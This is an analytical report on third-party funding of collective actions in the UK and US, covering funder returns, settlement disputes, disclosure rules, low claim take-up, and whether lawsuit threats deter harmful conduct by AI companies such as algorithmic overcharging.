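Funders can no longer assume that they will receive the multiple in their contract when a case settles for a small fraction of its claimed value. In the £8 example, the funder's average return was about 7 per cent a year. If half of its successes are poor settlements that pay only 1.5 times its outlay, the average return falls to about 2 per cent a year. Funders may respond by choosing stronger cases or estimating damages more modestly at the start.

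Funders did get some reassurance. Innsworth recovered its costs and made a profit from a case it might well have lost, without having to wait to see how many people claimed. The Tribunal also said its approach was not a guide for more successful settlements, so a funder whose case recovers half of the class's losses can reasonably ask for more.

Mastercard's success shows other companies that they can settle with the representative even if the funder objects. The best time to try may be after a ruling that weakens the claim. If the customers in version B lost an important point about how the algorithm worked, their representative might accept £50 million even if the funder wanted to appeal. But the Tribunal approved Mastercard's low offer because the rest of the claim looked weak, so it would have much less reason to approve a similar offer in a strong case.

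### Who can block a settlement?

UK law gives the funder a weak formal position. The funder can ask the Tribunal to hear its objections, as Innsworth did, but it cannot bring an ordinary appeal and must instead seek judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether the Tribunal's decision was lawful. Macfarlanes' *Competition Appeal Tribunal’s collective settlement distribution ruling upheld following funder’s judicial review* describes Innsworth's case as the first judicial review ruling on a settlement under the UK regime.

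This arrangement works only if the representative is willing to disagree with the funder. In January 2025 the Tribunal refused to certify a claim against Apple and Amazon because the proposed representative, law professor Christine Riefa, had not shown that she was independent and robust enough to protect the class. The Tribunal showed a similar concern when it criticised the salmon claimants' director for not questioning the budget. A representative who does not question costs at the start may not resist pressure over a settlement later.

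Merricks did resist, and his funder then brought a claim against him. A duty to maximise the funder's return can conflict with the duty to act for the class, especially when the funder wants to risk a trial. Future representatives have good reason to ask for a contract that puts the class first and protects the representative who follows legal advice to settle.

Contracts can also provide a quicker way to resolve disagreements. The Association of Litigation Funders, the British industry's self-regulatory body, requires its members to refer disputes over settlement to an independent senior barrister. That may work well for deciding whether an offer is reasonable, but it cannot replace the Tribunal's approval, because the barrister resolves a dispute between the funder and the representative in which the class has no part.

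In the United States, the funder Burford Capital stopped a client from settling. Burford had financed price-fixing claims by Sysco, a food distributor, against its meat suppliers. When Sysco wanted to settle some of the claims for less than Burford thought they were worth, Burford got an order from arbitrators blocking the settlements. Sysco asked a federal court to overturn the order, but the two sides then resolved their dispute and Sysco transferred its claims to a Burford company.

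Aloisi (2026) argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that courts should not let funders replace the original claimant in this way, partly because the American legal system encourages settlement. A similar takeover is less likely in a class action, because American judges must approve class settlements too. But even Sysco, a large company with its own lawyers, could not settle freely. The £8 customers would have no chance of controlling a funder without a court's help.

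### The American fight over disclosing funders

American judges cannot check a funder's influence if they do not know the funder exists. In September 2026, a group of companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Chubb and Walmart asked the federal judiciary for stricter disclosure, according to Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule*. The companies complained that the present rules let funders operate "in the shadows".

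Hemenway (2026), in *Senator Grassley Adds to Fight for Federal TPLF Disclosure*, reports that a letter signed by Amazon and Anthropic backed a proposal from two groups that campaign for businesses facing lawsuits. Claimants would have to reveal the identity of any funder with a financial interest in the case, along with the funding agreement. Both companies have faced large collective claims. This gives them an obvious interest in the proposal and helps to explain why they want to see the agreement as well as the funder's name, but it does not make their arguments wrong.

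Supporters of disclosure say it would reveal conflicts of interest and foreign influence. Senator Chuck Grassley, who has introduced a disclosure bill covering class actions and other large cases, wrote to the judiciary's rule-making committee in October. He argued that funders often put profit before justice and that foreign investors can use lawsuits to learn trade secrets. Law360's *Biz Coalition Pushes For Litigation Funding Disclosure Bill* describes a separate letter urging Congress to impose strict disclosure rules on funders with foreign investors.

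Some opponents of funding want more than disclosure. In a letter to the Treasury, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accuses funders of avoiding tax and paying "predatory" lawyers to bring "dubious claims" (*Comments on Third-Party Litigation Funding*, 2026). If funders mostly backed dubious claims, courts should dismiss many of them, but that expectation fits poorly with the Iowa study. However, a weak claim can survive an early motion to dismiss and still be expensive to defend.

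Funders object most to revealing their contracts. Burford Capital argues that open-ended disclosure orders lead to expensive side disputes that delay a decision on the merits. According to the R Street Institute's *Time to Shine Light on Dark Third-Party Litigation Funding*, funders also say that documents prepared for them are usually "work product", material created for a lawsuit that the other side normally cannot see. *Litigation Finance Under Scrutiny* (2025) suggests that broad rules may bring little benefit and deter legitimate funding.

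Disclosing the funding might even hurt defendants. In a mock-jury experiment with more than 2,500 Americans, Bedi found that telling people about the funding made them more likely to favour the funded claimant (*Measuring the Value of Litigation Finance*). This is a reason not to tell juries, but it has little bearing on whether to tell judges. Bedi has argued publicly in favour of litigation funding, though the experiment can be judged on its merits.

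How disclosure affects bargaining depends on what claimants must reveal. The funder's name lets a judge look for conflicts of interest, and it may help the claimants by showing the company that they can afford a trial. The funder's budget and fee are more useful to the company, which can use them to work out when the claimants will feel most pressure to settle. A sensible compromise would be to disclose the funder's identity and any power over settlement to everyone, but the financial terms only to the judge.

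The rule-making committee may not act soon. Hemenway reports that the minutes of its April meeting show concern that no single rule could cover every type of funding in such a fast-changing industry. Meanwhile, states are taking different approaches. Ohio's new law regulates funders but stops well short of making all parties reveal outside funding in court (Fisher, 2026, *New Ohio law has AG reviewing litigation-funding contracts*).

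### What the public loses when a case settles

A settlement can pay customers who were overcharged £8 each without anyone learning how the algorithm overcharged them. The company usually admits nothing, and no court decides whether it broke the law. Customers of another company that uses the same software cannot use the settlement as proof of a breach, so they have to prove one themselves.

Most of the evidence stays private. In England, claimants can generally use documents they get through disclosure only in that case, unless somebody reads them out or refers to them at a public hearing. American courts often impose similar limits through protective orders. If the parties settle before trial, the algorithm's design and the company's internal tests may never become public, even if the claimants' experts have studied them for years.

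The public learns more from a case that settles late than from one that settles early. Merricks's solicitor counted more than 30 rulings in the Mastercard case, and anyone bringing a similar claim can learn from them. The Tribunal also published its reasons for approving the settlement, including its view of the claim's weaknesses. An early settlement over a pricing algorithm might produce only a short judgment on whether the amount was fair.

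Companies may pay extra for this privacy, and the more a public ruling would help other victims, the more a company will pay to prevent one. In the example at the start of this section, the most the company would pay was £175 million. Suppose losing at trial would also lead customers in other countries to bring successful claims worth £50 million. With an even chance of losing, the company should now be willing to pay up to £200 million to avoid a judgment. That is enough to satisfy even the class that had to pay its funder £60 million first, so a case that would have gone to trial now settles.

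The class and the funder both gain from accepting that money, and the representative's duty is to the class. The Tribunal could encourage the parties to publish a short description of what the algorithm did, but the company would then probably offer less.

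## What do funders earn, and how much reaches the people harmed?

Funders of UK collective actions have had results ranging from a total loss to more than twice their money, but very little has reached the people the cases were meant to compensate. Which?'s *Response to the opt-out collective actions regime review call for evidence* notes that ten years after the regime began, class members had received only about £216,500, all from one settlement over rail fares. A victory against Apple may bring consumers more than £1 billion, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal had not set the amount by July 2026.

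### Two ways to measure a return

Funders usually report two figures, the return on capital and the annual rate of return. Return on capital is the profit as a percentage of the outlay. A funder that spends £20 million and receives £60 million makes a profit of £40 million, so its return on capital is 200 per cent, equivalent to a multiple of three. The annual rate of return also takes account of how long the money was tied up. If the £60 million arrives after three years, the annual rate is 44 per cent. After six years it is 20 per cent, and after ten it is 12 per cent.

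Delay therefore matters a great deal in the UK. *2026 UK Competition Collective Actions Report* (Davis, Celiktemur and Rudran, 2026) gives the average length of each stage of a case. Added together, the stages take a little over five years from filing to judgment, or about six if somebody appeals over certification. Paying the class and hearing any appeal against the judgment take further time. These averages are probably too low, because they leave out cases still stuck at a stage.

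### Why completed cases make returns look better

The same problem affects funders' own figures. Suppose a funder puts £10 million into each of ten cases. Within three years, four have succeeded and paid £25 million each, and one has failed. The funder can truthfully report that its completed cases returned twice their cost, or 26 per cent a year. Five years later, two of the remaining cases succeed, again for £25 million each, and three fail. All ten cases together have returned 1.5 times their cost, or just under 10 per cent a year.

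When strong claims settle early and companies fight weaker ones to the end, completed cases will look better than those still running. Omni Bridgeway's return of 40 per cent a year is based on completed cases, so it may overstate how well its whole portfolio is doing. It also excludes a net A$333 million reduction in the portfolio's estimated value that resulted from developments in its cases.

An average can also depend on one or two large wins. If one of the ten cases had paid £100 million and the other nine £50 million in total, the overall multiple would still be 1.5, but the funder would have lost £40 million on those nine. A high multiple on one successful case is therefore weak evidence that a funder is overpaid, because the profit may have to cover several losses, as well as staff and office costs that case returns often leave out.

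### What has happened to UK cases so far

Davis and colleagues counted 49 distinct applications to bring collective actions between 2016 and 2025, including some opt-in cases. By early February 2026, the Tribunal had certified 27 of them, at least in part, and four had reached a final judgment. The class won only one of those four, though two of the defeats came from a single trial over rail fares.

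| Case | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BT landline prices | Lost at trial, 2024 | Nothing |
| Rail fares, Stagecoach | Settled, 2024 | Up to £25 million in damages, plus costs |
| Rail fares, other operators | Lost at trial, 2025 | Nothing |
| Mastercard fees | Settled, 2025 | £200 million |
| Car shipping | Settled in stages, 2023 to 2026 | £92.75 million, including costs |
| Apple's App Store, consumers | Won at trial, 2025 | Possibly £1.2 billion to £1.5 billion |
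| Google's Play Store, developers | Settled, 2026 | £260 million |

The first trial was *Le Patourel v BT*, over the prices BT charged landline customers who either had no broadband or bought it separately. Simmons & Simmons' *Collective Proceedings in the CAT* (2026) records that the class representative lost in December 2024 and tried unsuccessfully to appeal. The Tribunal found that BT's prices were excessive but not unfair, and the law requires claimants to prove both. This is a serious risk for the £8 claim, because the customers could prove that a dominant company's algorithm charged them more than a competitive price and still lose.

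The car shipping case went much better. It relied on the European Commission's finding of a cartel, and the settlements came to between 43 and 108 per cent of what the claimants' expert thought the whole claim was worth. But the Mastercard claim also relied on a Commission decision, and New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2026) puts its settlement at 1.4 per cent of the original £14 billion claim. A regulator's finding therefore does not guarantee a good result.

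Google's £260 million settlement with app developers is the largest so far. The developers had sought more than £1 billion (Law360, *Google To Pay £260M To End UK Play Store Collective Action*), and the Tribunal approved the deal (Law360, *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*). A separate collective action against Google over the Android app market, also for more than £1 billion, has gone to trial (Law360, *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*).

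Other claims have been dropped, wholly or partly, for lack of funding. The CMA found that several makers of musical instruments had unlawfully controlled the retail prices of their products. Five follow-on claims against the manufacturers should have been relatively easy to prove, but the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the proposed representative withdrew them because she could not get funding. Even Which?, a well-known consumer group, had to withdraw part of its claim over Apple's iCloud storage after funding difficulties (Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding*).

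Davis and colleagues write that, before the Apple judgment, funders had been signalling a move away from the UK because the results did not seem to justify the investment. There were nine new cases in 2022 and nine in 2023. The number rose to eleven in 2024, the first full year after PACCAR, then fell to five in 2025, all against large technology companies. The drop came after the BT defeat and the Mastercard settlement, but with so few cases a year it could be chance.

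### Kent v Apple

Rachael Kent's case against Apple is the best evidence so far that a funded lawsuit can win compensation for small losses spread across millions of people. Apple typically took a 30 per cent commission on apps and digital content sold through its App Store. In October 2025 the Tribunal found that Apple had abused its dominance by shutting out rival app stores and payment services, tying its payment service to the App Store, and charging developers excessive and unfair prices.

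The Tribunal measured the overcharge against a commission of 17.5 per cent for distributing apps and 10 per cent for handling payments within them. It found that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to their customers. On a £10 app, for example, Apple would have taken £3 when it should have taken £1.75. The overcharge was £1.25, and the customer paid about 63p of it.

Kent's lawyers calculated damages of £1.2 billion, including interest, for October 2015 to February 2024, according to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*. Other estimates go up to £1.5 billion. The class has about 20 million people, so £1.2 billion would average £60 each before any deductions.

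The claimants will have to wait for their money. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's July order in *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2026) formally allows the claims and adds simple interest at 8 per cent a year, but the Tribunal will set the total only after the two sides exchange calculations. Unless the Tribunal orders earlier payment, Apple need not pay until any appeal is over. The Tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal, so Apple went to the Court of Appeal, which planned to consider permission and the appeal at one hearing (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*). The order covers losses only up to 15 November 2024, because the Tribunal refused Kent's attempts to extend the claim.

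### Gutmann v Stagecoach: £216,000 for passengers

The rail-fares case concerned passengers with London Travelcards, which cover journeys within certain zones. A passenger travelling further needs only a cheaper "boundary fare" from the edge of the last zone covered. Justin Gutmann alleged that train companies did not make these fares easy enough to buy, so passengers paid twice for part of their journey. Stagecoach denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024, shortly before the trial.

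The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited and Another* (2025) describes the settlement in unusual detail. Stagecoach agreed to pay up to £25 million in damages, depending on how many passengers claimed, plus £4.75 million towards the costs of the case and £750,000 towards finding and paying passengers. If passengers claimed less than £10.2 million, Gutmann could ask for the difference to cover further costs, including the lawyers' and funder's fees. Stagecoach would keep any other unclaimed money.

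About 1.4 million passengers may have been eligible. The administrator received 15,274 claims in the six months allowed and rejected more than half of them, for reasons including fraud, duplication and missing evidence. That left 7,290 valid claims worth an average of about £30. A few late additions brought the total to £216,725, or 0.9 per cent of the £25 million. About 0.5 per cent of potentially eligible passengers made a valid claim.

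Stagecoach ended up paying about £15.7 million, which went to the following recipients.

| Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | £0.22 million | 1.4% |
| Access to Justice Foundation | £3.78 million | 24.1% |
| Earlier payment towards costs, mostly to the funder | £4.75 million | 30.3% |
| Solicitors and barristers, from unclaimed money | £4.48 million | 28.5% |
| Funder, from unclaimed money | £1.29 million | 8.2% |
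| Insurers, from unclaimed money | £0.43 million | 2.7% |
| Finding and paying passengers | £0.75 million | 4.8% |

Delivering each £1 that passengers received cost almost £3.50. The original settlement did not include the charity. Gutmann, the lawyers, the funder and the insurers later agreed to give up part of the unclaimed money so that passengers and the charity would receive £4 million between them.

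The settlement also gave the lawyers and funder a reason to want fewer claims, as Legal Futures' *Train case lawyers will be paid more if fewer people claim damages* pointed out when the Tribunal approved it. Until claims reached £10.2 million, each pound paid to passengers reduced the amount left for the lawyers and funder by a pound. There is no sign that they discouraged claims. Gutmann's side redesigned the website, dropped a demand for proof of residency and advertised on the London Underground. The Tribunal said that nobody had behaved improperly, but concluded that the case "cannot be considered a success overall".

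### What did the funder earn?

Woodsford, which funded the rail-fares case, did well or badly from it depending on what counts as its investment. The Tribunal attributed a third of Woodsford's spending on the first group of claims to Stagecoach, one of three defendants in that group. It also included in the investment £687,500 that Woodsford charged for agreeing to cover the other side's costs. On that basis, Woodsford received 2.34 times its investment.

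| What counts as the investment | Funder's outlay | Funder's receipts | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on the Stagecoach claim | £2.0 million | £6.4 million | 3.1 |
| The same, plus the charge for covering costs | £2.7 million | £6.4 million | 2.3 |
| Money spent on all three defendants | £6.1 million | £7.1 million | 1.2 |

Even the last line leaves out the cost of losing. In October 2025 the Tribunal ruled that the other train companies, which it assumed were dominant, had not abused their position, partly because they had restricted sales of boundary fares out of concern about fraud. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited* (2026) records that Woodsford then paid one of these companies £7.5 million towards its legal costs. If Woodsford bore all of that itself, it received only about half of what it spent. Insurers probably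 covered a good part of the payment, since the Tribunal expected them to make a significant loss. A funder that counted the Stagecoach settlement as a completed case would still report a success, even though the litigation as a whole may have lost it money.

### Why so few people claimed

Gutmann's explanation for the low take-up is plausible. Stagecoach stopped running the trains in August 2017, so passengers had to remember journeys from at least seven years earlier. No UK collective settlement had reached this stage before, and people who regularly hear warnings about scams may not want to type their bank details into an unfamiliar website. The Department for Business and Trade adds that people may decide the sum is not worth the effort. That would be reasonable for £8, and for many people it would be for £30 too.

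American settlements suggest that take-up need not be below 1 per cent, but it is usually low. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 consumer settlements. Where people had to file a claim, the median claims rate was 9 per cent. The average weighted by the number of people notified was only 4 per cent, because the largest cases tended to have lower rates. Administrators had contacted these people directly, whereas Gutmann's team had to rely heavily on publicity. The American figures are therefore a better guide to what a company with a good customer list might achieve by sending out claim forms.

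Gutmann's side had hoped that 10 to 20 per cent of passengers would claim, which would have been a good rate even by American standards. The Tribunal doubted that 10 per cent was realistic but approved the settlement because Gutmann might well have lost at trial. It now wants much more work on how many people are likely to claim before it approves a settlement and, where appropriate, before it certifies a case.

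### Could AI companies pay people directly?

People don't need to fill in a claim form if the company knows who lost money, how much they lost and how to pay them. Many AI services hold customers' names and payment details, which train companies often lack for people who bought a ticket at a station. But to pay customers directly, an AI company would also need to know which of them lost money and how much.

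| Harm | Does the company know who was affected? | Can it calculate each loss? | Can it pay them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 subscription overcharge | Yes | Yes, once the parties agree a formula | Yes, for current customers |
| App Store commission | Yes | Yes, from purchase records | Yes, for current customers |
| Use of data by a free service | Usually | Only by a rough formula | Often not without asking for bank details |
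| Bad advice from a chatbot | Perhaps, from saved conversations | No, because the loss depends on what the user did next | Yes, if the user pays for the service |
| Biased hiring tool | Yes, with employers' help | No, because nobody knows who would have got the job | Not without asking for bank details |
| Face images collected from the web | Often not | No | No |

The overcharge is the easiest harm to compensate. Suppose a settlement in version B leaves £100 million for the 40 million customers, or £2.50 each. If customers have to fill in a form and 1 per cent do, the class gets £1 million. If the company credits accounts automatically and 70 per cent of the customers still subscribe, the class gets £70 million. Former customers would need a refund to an old bank card or a message asking for new details, which some would never answer.

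Apple could presumably also calculate the refunds itself, from its own purchase records. Hausfeld's *CAT rules unanimously in favour of Dr Kent against Apple's App Store* says users can check whether they are eligible by looking at the purchase history in their account. There seems to be little reason to make 20 million people prove to Apple what they bought.

However, direct payment would not raise total payouts in proportion to take-up. Stagecoach offered up to £25 million when neither it nor the Tribunal expected claims to exceed £10.2 million. A company that knew it would have to pay every customer would probably offer a smaller total. Customers should also get cash if they want it, because a credit usable only on the company's own service may keep them subscribing. An independent administrator would need to check the calculations, since the company saves money whenever it leaves somebody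 out.

### The July 2026 proposals

The government's July 2026 consultation includes several changes to how money reaches the class. BCLP reports that defendants might help to contact and pay eligible customers, because they often have the necessary details. This could make a large difference in cases about online overcharges. The Tribunal's website would also link to genuine claim websites, so that people could check whether an offer of compensation was a scam. That change is sensible and inexpensive, but it would do little for people who have never heard of the case.

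The proposal to pay funders before the class would remove the conflict of interest in the Stagecoach settlement, where the funder benefited because few customers claimed. But the funder would then be paid even if no money reached customers, so the Tribunal would need to examine the distribution plan before it released the money.

The government is also considering who should get money that nobody claims. At present, unclaimed damages after a judgment go to the Access to Justice Foundation unless the Tribunal uses them to cover the representative's costs. In a settlement, the parties can agree to return unclaimed money to the defendant, which is why £14.8 million of the £25 million stayed with Stagecoach. New Law Journal's *Unclaimed funds for access to justice* (2025) reports that the Foundation wants leftover settlement money to go to a justice charity instead of entirely to defendants,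 lawyers or funders. The Foundation has also suggested a government portal where people could claim.

The consultation asks whether unclaimed money should go to the Foundation, Which? or both, according to Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions*. Which? has the advantage of working more directly for consumers. But it also brings collective actions itself, and a representative should not benefit when its own class members fail to claim. The government could avoid this by excluding Which? from unclaimed money in its own cases.

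### Does it matter who gets the money?

Critics say payouts like the one to rail passengers show that the system serves investors. The Global Legal Post's *Justice charity gets £3.7m unclaimed settlement windfall amid controversy over low take-up* describes an intervention in the rail-fares case by Fair Civil Justice, a campaign group that opposes collective actions and wants tighter controls on funding. The Tribunal has some sympathy with this concern and said that outcomes mainly benefiting those who run and finance a case, rather than the class or charity, "are not in the public interest".

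Defenders reply that a company's incentive to behave well depends on how much it pays, regardless of who receives the money. Hausfeld, which represents many claimants, told the government in 2021 that the possibility of a collective action deters companies from breaking competition law. The Transparency Task Force's *Response to the Department for Business & Trade Call for Evidence* (2025) says that the regime has been effective at "exposing misconduct and delivering compensation" and needs only refinement. The claim about compensation was hard to support in October 2025, because class members had received only the £216,000 paid to passengers.

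The critics are right only if the rail-fares result is typical of funded cases, rather than a bad start involving old train journeys and an unfamiliar process, and if funding is a large part of the problem. But a claim form for £30 would probably have put off most passengers even if a charity had paid for the lawsuit. The critics' case will be much weaker if Apple's customers receive most of what the Tribunal awards them. If they receive 1 per cent of it, it will be hard to blame low payouts on the process being new.

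The defenders' argument holds only if companies pay mainly when they have broken the law. Stagecoach's settlement is a poor example, because the Tribunal later cleared other companies of similar conduct. The argument also requires the company to pay the same amount however many people claim. Apple must pay the full award, but Stagecoach kept more of its money because so few passengers came forward. Even if deterrence depends only on what the company pays, that justifies paying funders only enough to bring good cases. The rest could go to customers or a charity without making the company any less careful.

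## Does the threat of funded lawsuits make AI companies more careful?

The threat probably makes companies more careful about harms that are cheap to prevent, but it only weakly deters harms that earn them a lot of money, such as the £8 overcharge. Most studies of American class actions find that companies behave better when they are easier to sue. None of the main studies separates cases with outside funders from other class actions, and none is about AI.

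### What the £8 overcharge could cost the company

In the standard economic account, the law deters a company if the company expects to pay more than it gains from breaking the law. For a funded collective action, the expected payment is:

chance of detection × chance of a funded and certified case × (defence costs + chance of paying × amount paid)

Suppose that in version B there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone detects the overcharge. If someone does, there is a 50 per cent chance that a funder backs the case and the Tribunal certifies it. The company then spends £20 million on its defence and has a 50 per cent chance of paying £96 million. Its expected cost is 0.3 × 0.5 × (£20 million + 0.5 × £96 million), or £10.2 million. The overcharge brings in £320 million, so a company that cared only about money would go ahead.

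These chances are guesses, but no set of chances would close the gap on its own.

| Change | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| None | £10.2 million |
| Detection is certain | £34 million |
| A funded and certified case is certain after detection | £20.4 million |
| Payment is certain once the case goes ahead | £17.4 million |
| All three are certain | £116 million |
| The company pays the full £320 million, at the original odds | £27 million |
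| The company pays triple the loss, at the original odds | £75 million |
| All three are certain and the company pays the full £320 million | £340 million |

Even a company certain to be sued and to settle for £96 million would keep £204 million. Triple damages, which American antitrust law allows, would help much more. The company would then lose money on the overcharge if the chance of it being both detected and challenged in a funded case rose from 15 per cent to above 64 per cent.

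A lawsuit can also stop the conduct. Suppose the overcharge brings in £80 million a year for four years. A court order that ended it after two years would cost the company £160 million. If the chance of such an order is 7.5 per cent, the same as the chance of a payment, it adds £12 million to the expected cost, more than the payment adds. But UK cases take over five years on average to reach judgment, so a lawsuit would cut the overcharge short only if the company changed its prices early, perhaps because the claim had drawn attention to them.

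Lost reputation is harder to estimate. To close the rest of the gap, the lawsuit would have to drive away business worth about £2.1 billion, or more than £50 per customer. A company with many rivals might lose that much, but a dominant company is less likely to, because its customers have few alternatives. Yet a UK opt-out claim over one company's prices depends on that company being dominant.

The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies. *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?* (Fitzpatrick, 2022) cites a few studies in which the risk to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money at stake. *Comparative Deterrence from Private Enforcement and Criminal Enforcement* (Lande and Davis, 2011) reports little sign that antitrust defendants suffer much reputational damage. *Compensation's Role in Deterrence* (Gold, 2016) argues that the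 damage depends partly on compensation, because the public cares whether victims get paid. If so, lawsuits may deter less when few victims claim compensation, even if the company pays the same amount.

The calculation changes if the company gains little from the harm. Suppose a faulty chatbot gives bad advice that costs customers £320 million but earns its maker nothing, in a country where the customers can sue as a group. If £5 million of testing would prevent the fault, an expected payment of £10.2 million is enough to make testing worthwhile for the company. Simard's *A View from Within the Fortune 500* sets out the usual economic model of precaution, in which a company spends on prevention up to its expected liability plus its expected defence costs. Under this model, the threat would be too weak to make the company test if testing cost £15 million, even though customers would lose more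 than twenty times that amount.

### Too few lawsuits and too many

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that penalties should be higher when offenders are less likely to be caught. William Landes later applied the idea to antitrust law. As Lande and Davis explain, his rule sets the penalty at the harm to others divided by the chance of detecting and proving the offence. If the harm is £10 million and the chance is one in three, the penalty should be £30 million. For the £8 overcharge, with a harm of £320 million and a 7.5 per cent chance, the rule would require a penalty of nearly £4.3 billion. No UK court would award that in a collective action, because the damages are meant to compensate claimants.

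Becker's argument suggests that a government can enforce the law cheaply by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. Landes and Richard Posner pointed out in 1975 that this can fail when private enforcers keep the penalty. A larger penalty attracts more enforcers, so the chance of punishment rises when it should fall, and the law may deter too much. Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980 that private enforcement can also produce too little enforcement. A private enforcer acts only if the penalties cover its costs, whereas a government can afford to lose money on enforcement that prevents a great deal of harm. Version A of the £8 overcharge is an example, since no funder will spend £20 million to pursue a £40 million loss.

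Steven Shavell gave the more general reason why private lawsuits may not serve the public. Claimants decide whether to sue by comparing what they will spend with what they will receive. They ignore the costs they impose on the defendant and the courts, so they may sue too often. They also ignore the harm that the threat of a lawsuit prevents elsewhere, so they may sue too rarely.

Funders make the same comparison. Suppose a case would cost £20 million to bring and return only £15 million to its funder, but would persuade five other companies to correct overcharges of £40 million each. It would save customers £200 million, but no funder would back it. Another case might earn its funder £60 million and cost the company £20 million to defend. If the company had done nothing wrong and settled to avoid a trial, the case would change nobody's behaviour.

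Oxera thinks too few lawsuits may be at least as great a risk in the UK as too many, and warns that limits on funders' returns could discourage socially valuable cases. Critics of American class actions worry more about weak claims that defendants feel forced to settle. According to Juška's *The Effectiveness of Private Enforcement and Class Actions to Secure Antitrust Enforcement*, defenders reply that there is no reliable evidence that class actions have harmed antitrust litigation.

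AI can give rise to too few claims or too many. There will probably be too few over hidden pricing algorithms, because they are expensive to investigate and damages in most UK cases cannot exceed the loss. There may be too many when anyone can see the breach and the law allows damages far greater than the harm.

### Do companies behave better when they are easier to sue?

Researchers can rarely observe misconduct directly, because companies hide it. The best studies therefore use court rulings that suddenly made some companies harder to sue, and compare those companies with others the rulings did not affect.

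*Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Hopkins, 2018) examines an American appeals court ruling that helped companies defend themselves against shareholders' class actions. After the ruling, restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, increased among the affected companies relative to others. The increase was concentrated among companies most likely to face well-founded lawsuits. This is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits had deterred misreporting, because a general decline in accounting standards would not have affected those companies more than others.

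Researchers can also check whether the threat of a lawsuit matters by studying a ruling that was later reversed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*, explain that a 1999 ruling known as *Silicon Graphics* discouraged shareholder lawsuits against companies based in the western states, and that the *Tellabs* ruling effectively reversed it in 2007. If the threat matters, those companies' behaviour should change after the first ruling and change back after the second.

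Fitzpatrick reviews four other securities studies that support deterrence. Two found that foreign companies told shareholders less after a 2010 Supreme Court decision protected some of them from American class actions. A third, covering 1996 to 2010, found that companies at higher risk of a lawsuit disclosed more, and in plainer language. The gap narrowed after 2005, when regulators made the disclosures compulsory for everyone. The fourth, covering 1997 to 2008, found that companies manipulated their earnings less after shareholders sued another company in the same industry or region. One study found evidence against deterrence, because Canadian companies disclosed more than American ones despite facing a weaker threat of lawsuits. Fitzpatrick gives it less weight because the two countries differ in many other ways.

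These results are encouraging, but a company's shareholders are much better placed to sue than its customers. A false statement to investors is public, and lawyers can readily estimate the loss from share prices, whereas an £8 overcharge may leave no public trace.

A 1981 study of bread prices is closer to the overcharge. Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Gregory Sidak measured American bakers' markup on white bread over the cost of its ingredients between 1965 and 1976. They expected smaller markups when the Justice Department had more money to pursue price-fixing. According to Fitzpatrick, they found no such effect until 1972. They concluded that bakers had begun to fear private class actions, which settled for almost ten times as much as the government's fines. But lawsuits may not have caused the change, because federal price controls began in 1971 and wheat prices soared soon afterwards.

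Class actions can also stop a defendant from repeating the conduct it was sued for. Fitzpatrick examined every class settlement in US federal courts over two years and found that almost a quarter required the defendant to change its behaviour. In his best example, settlements banned banks from processing customers' card payments in whichever order produced the most overdraft fees, a practice very like a pricing algorithm. Critics say the banks could invent new fees instead. Fitzpatrick replies that the worst offenders would then have the highest prices and lose customers, but this assumes that customers notice the higher prices.

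Fitzpatrick has been an expert witness in dozens of class actions, and an endowment linked to the American trial lawyers' association supported his review. The review is a useful guide to the studies, but its claim that the evidence is "uncontroverted" is hard to reconcile with the Canadian result.

### Large payments and repeat offenders

Lande and Davis compared private antitrust lawsuits with the Justice Department's criminal antitrust cases. In 40 large private cases that ended between 1990 and 2007, defendants paid between $18 billion and $19.6 billion. Over the same period, the criminal cases produced about $4.4 billion in fines and restitution. Even after Lande and Davis counted each year in prison as a $6 million fine and tripled the weight of fines on individuals, the criminal total was under $6.8 billion. A year in prison would have to count as at least $43 million for the two totals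 to be equal.

The study measures how much companies paid, not whether they behaved better, and all the payments came from companies that the threat of lawsuits had failed to deter. It is also weak evidence on detection, because the government had taken some successful action too in 24 of the 40 cases. The other 16 cases still recovered roughly $7.6 billion, more than the government's total. Private lawsuits clearly increase what a company can expect to pay once somebody has found the harm.

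Companies can respond to that expectation only if they see the lawsuit coming. Simard sent a questionnaire to the top lawyer at every Fortune 500 company and received 49 replies. Among those whose companies had faced small-claim class actions based on new legal theories, 75 per cent rated their ability to anticipate the claims as low. For well-established theories, 75 per cent rated it as high. The first lawsuit over a pricing algorithm may deter very little because few companies will have expected it, but it could warn other companies.

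However, 84 per cent of the companies that had faced a well-established type of claim had also faced an earlier version of it. Companies that closely followed lawsuits against their competitors were no better at avoiding similar ones. Simard concludes that these class actions may deter less than people expect. Fitzpatrick cites the same survey to show that companies can predict lawsuits. Both readings are reasonable, because a company may foresee a lawsuit and still decide that the conduct is worth the cost.

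The 84 per cent figure probably makes deterrence look weaker than it is. It comes from 25 companies that had all faced the later type of claim, so it leaves out any company that changed its conduct after an earlier lawsuit and was never sued again. Some of the lawsuits may also have concerned the same conduct, before the company had time to change it.

Managers' incentives can weaken the threat too. An executive who approves an unlawful pricing system may have left by the time a court awards damages. Fitzpatrick answers that companies can delay executives' pay or take it back, and that executives who ignored lawsuits because they expected to leave first would ignore lost customers as well. The comparison with lost customers is less persuasive for slow cases, because customers may leave within months, whereas a collective action can take many years to reach trial.

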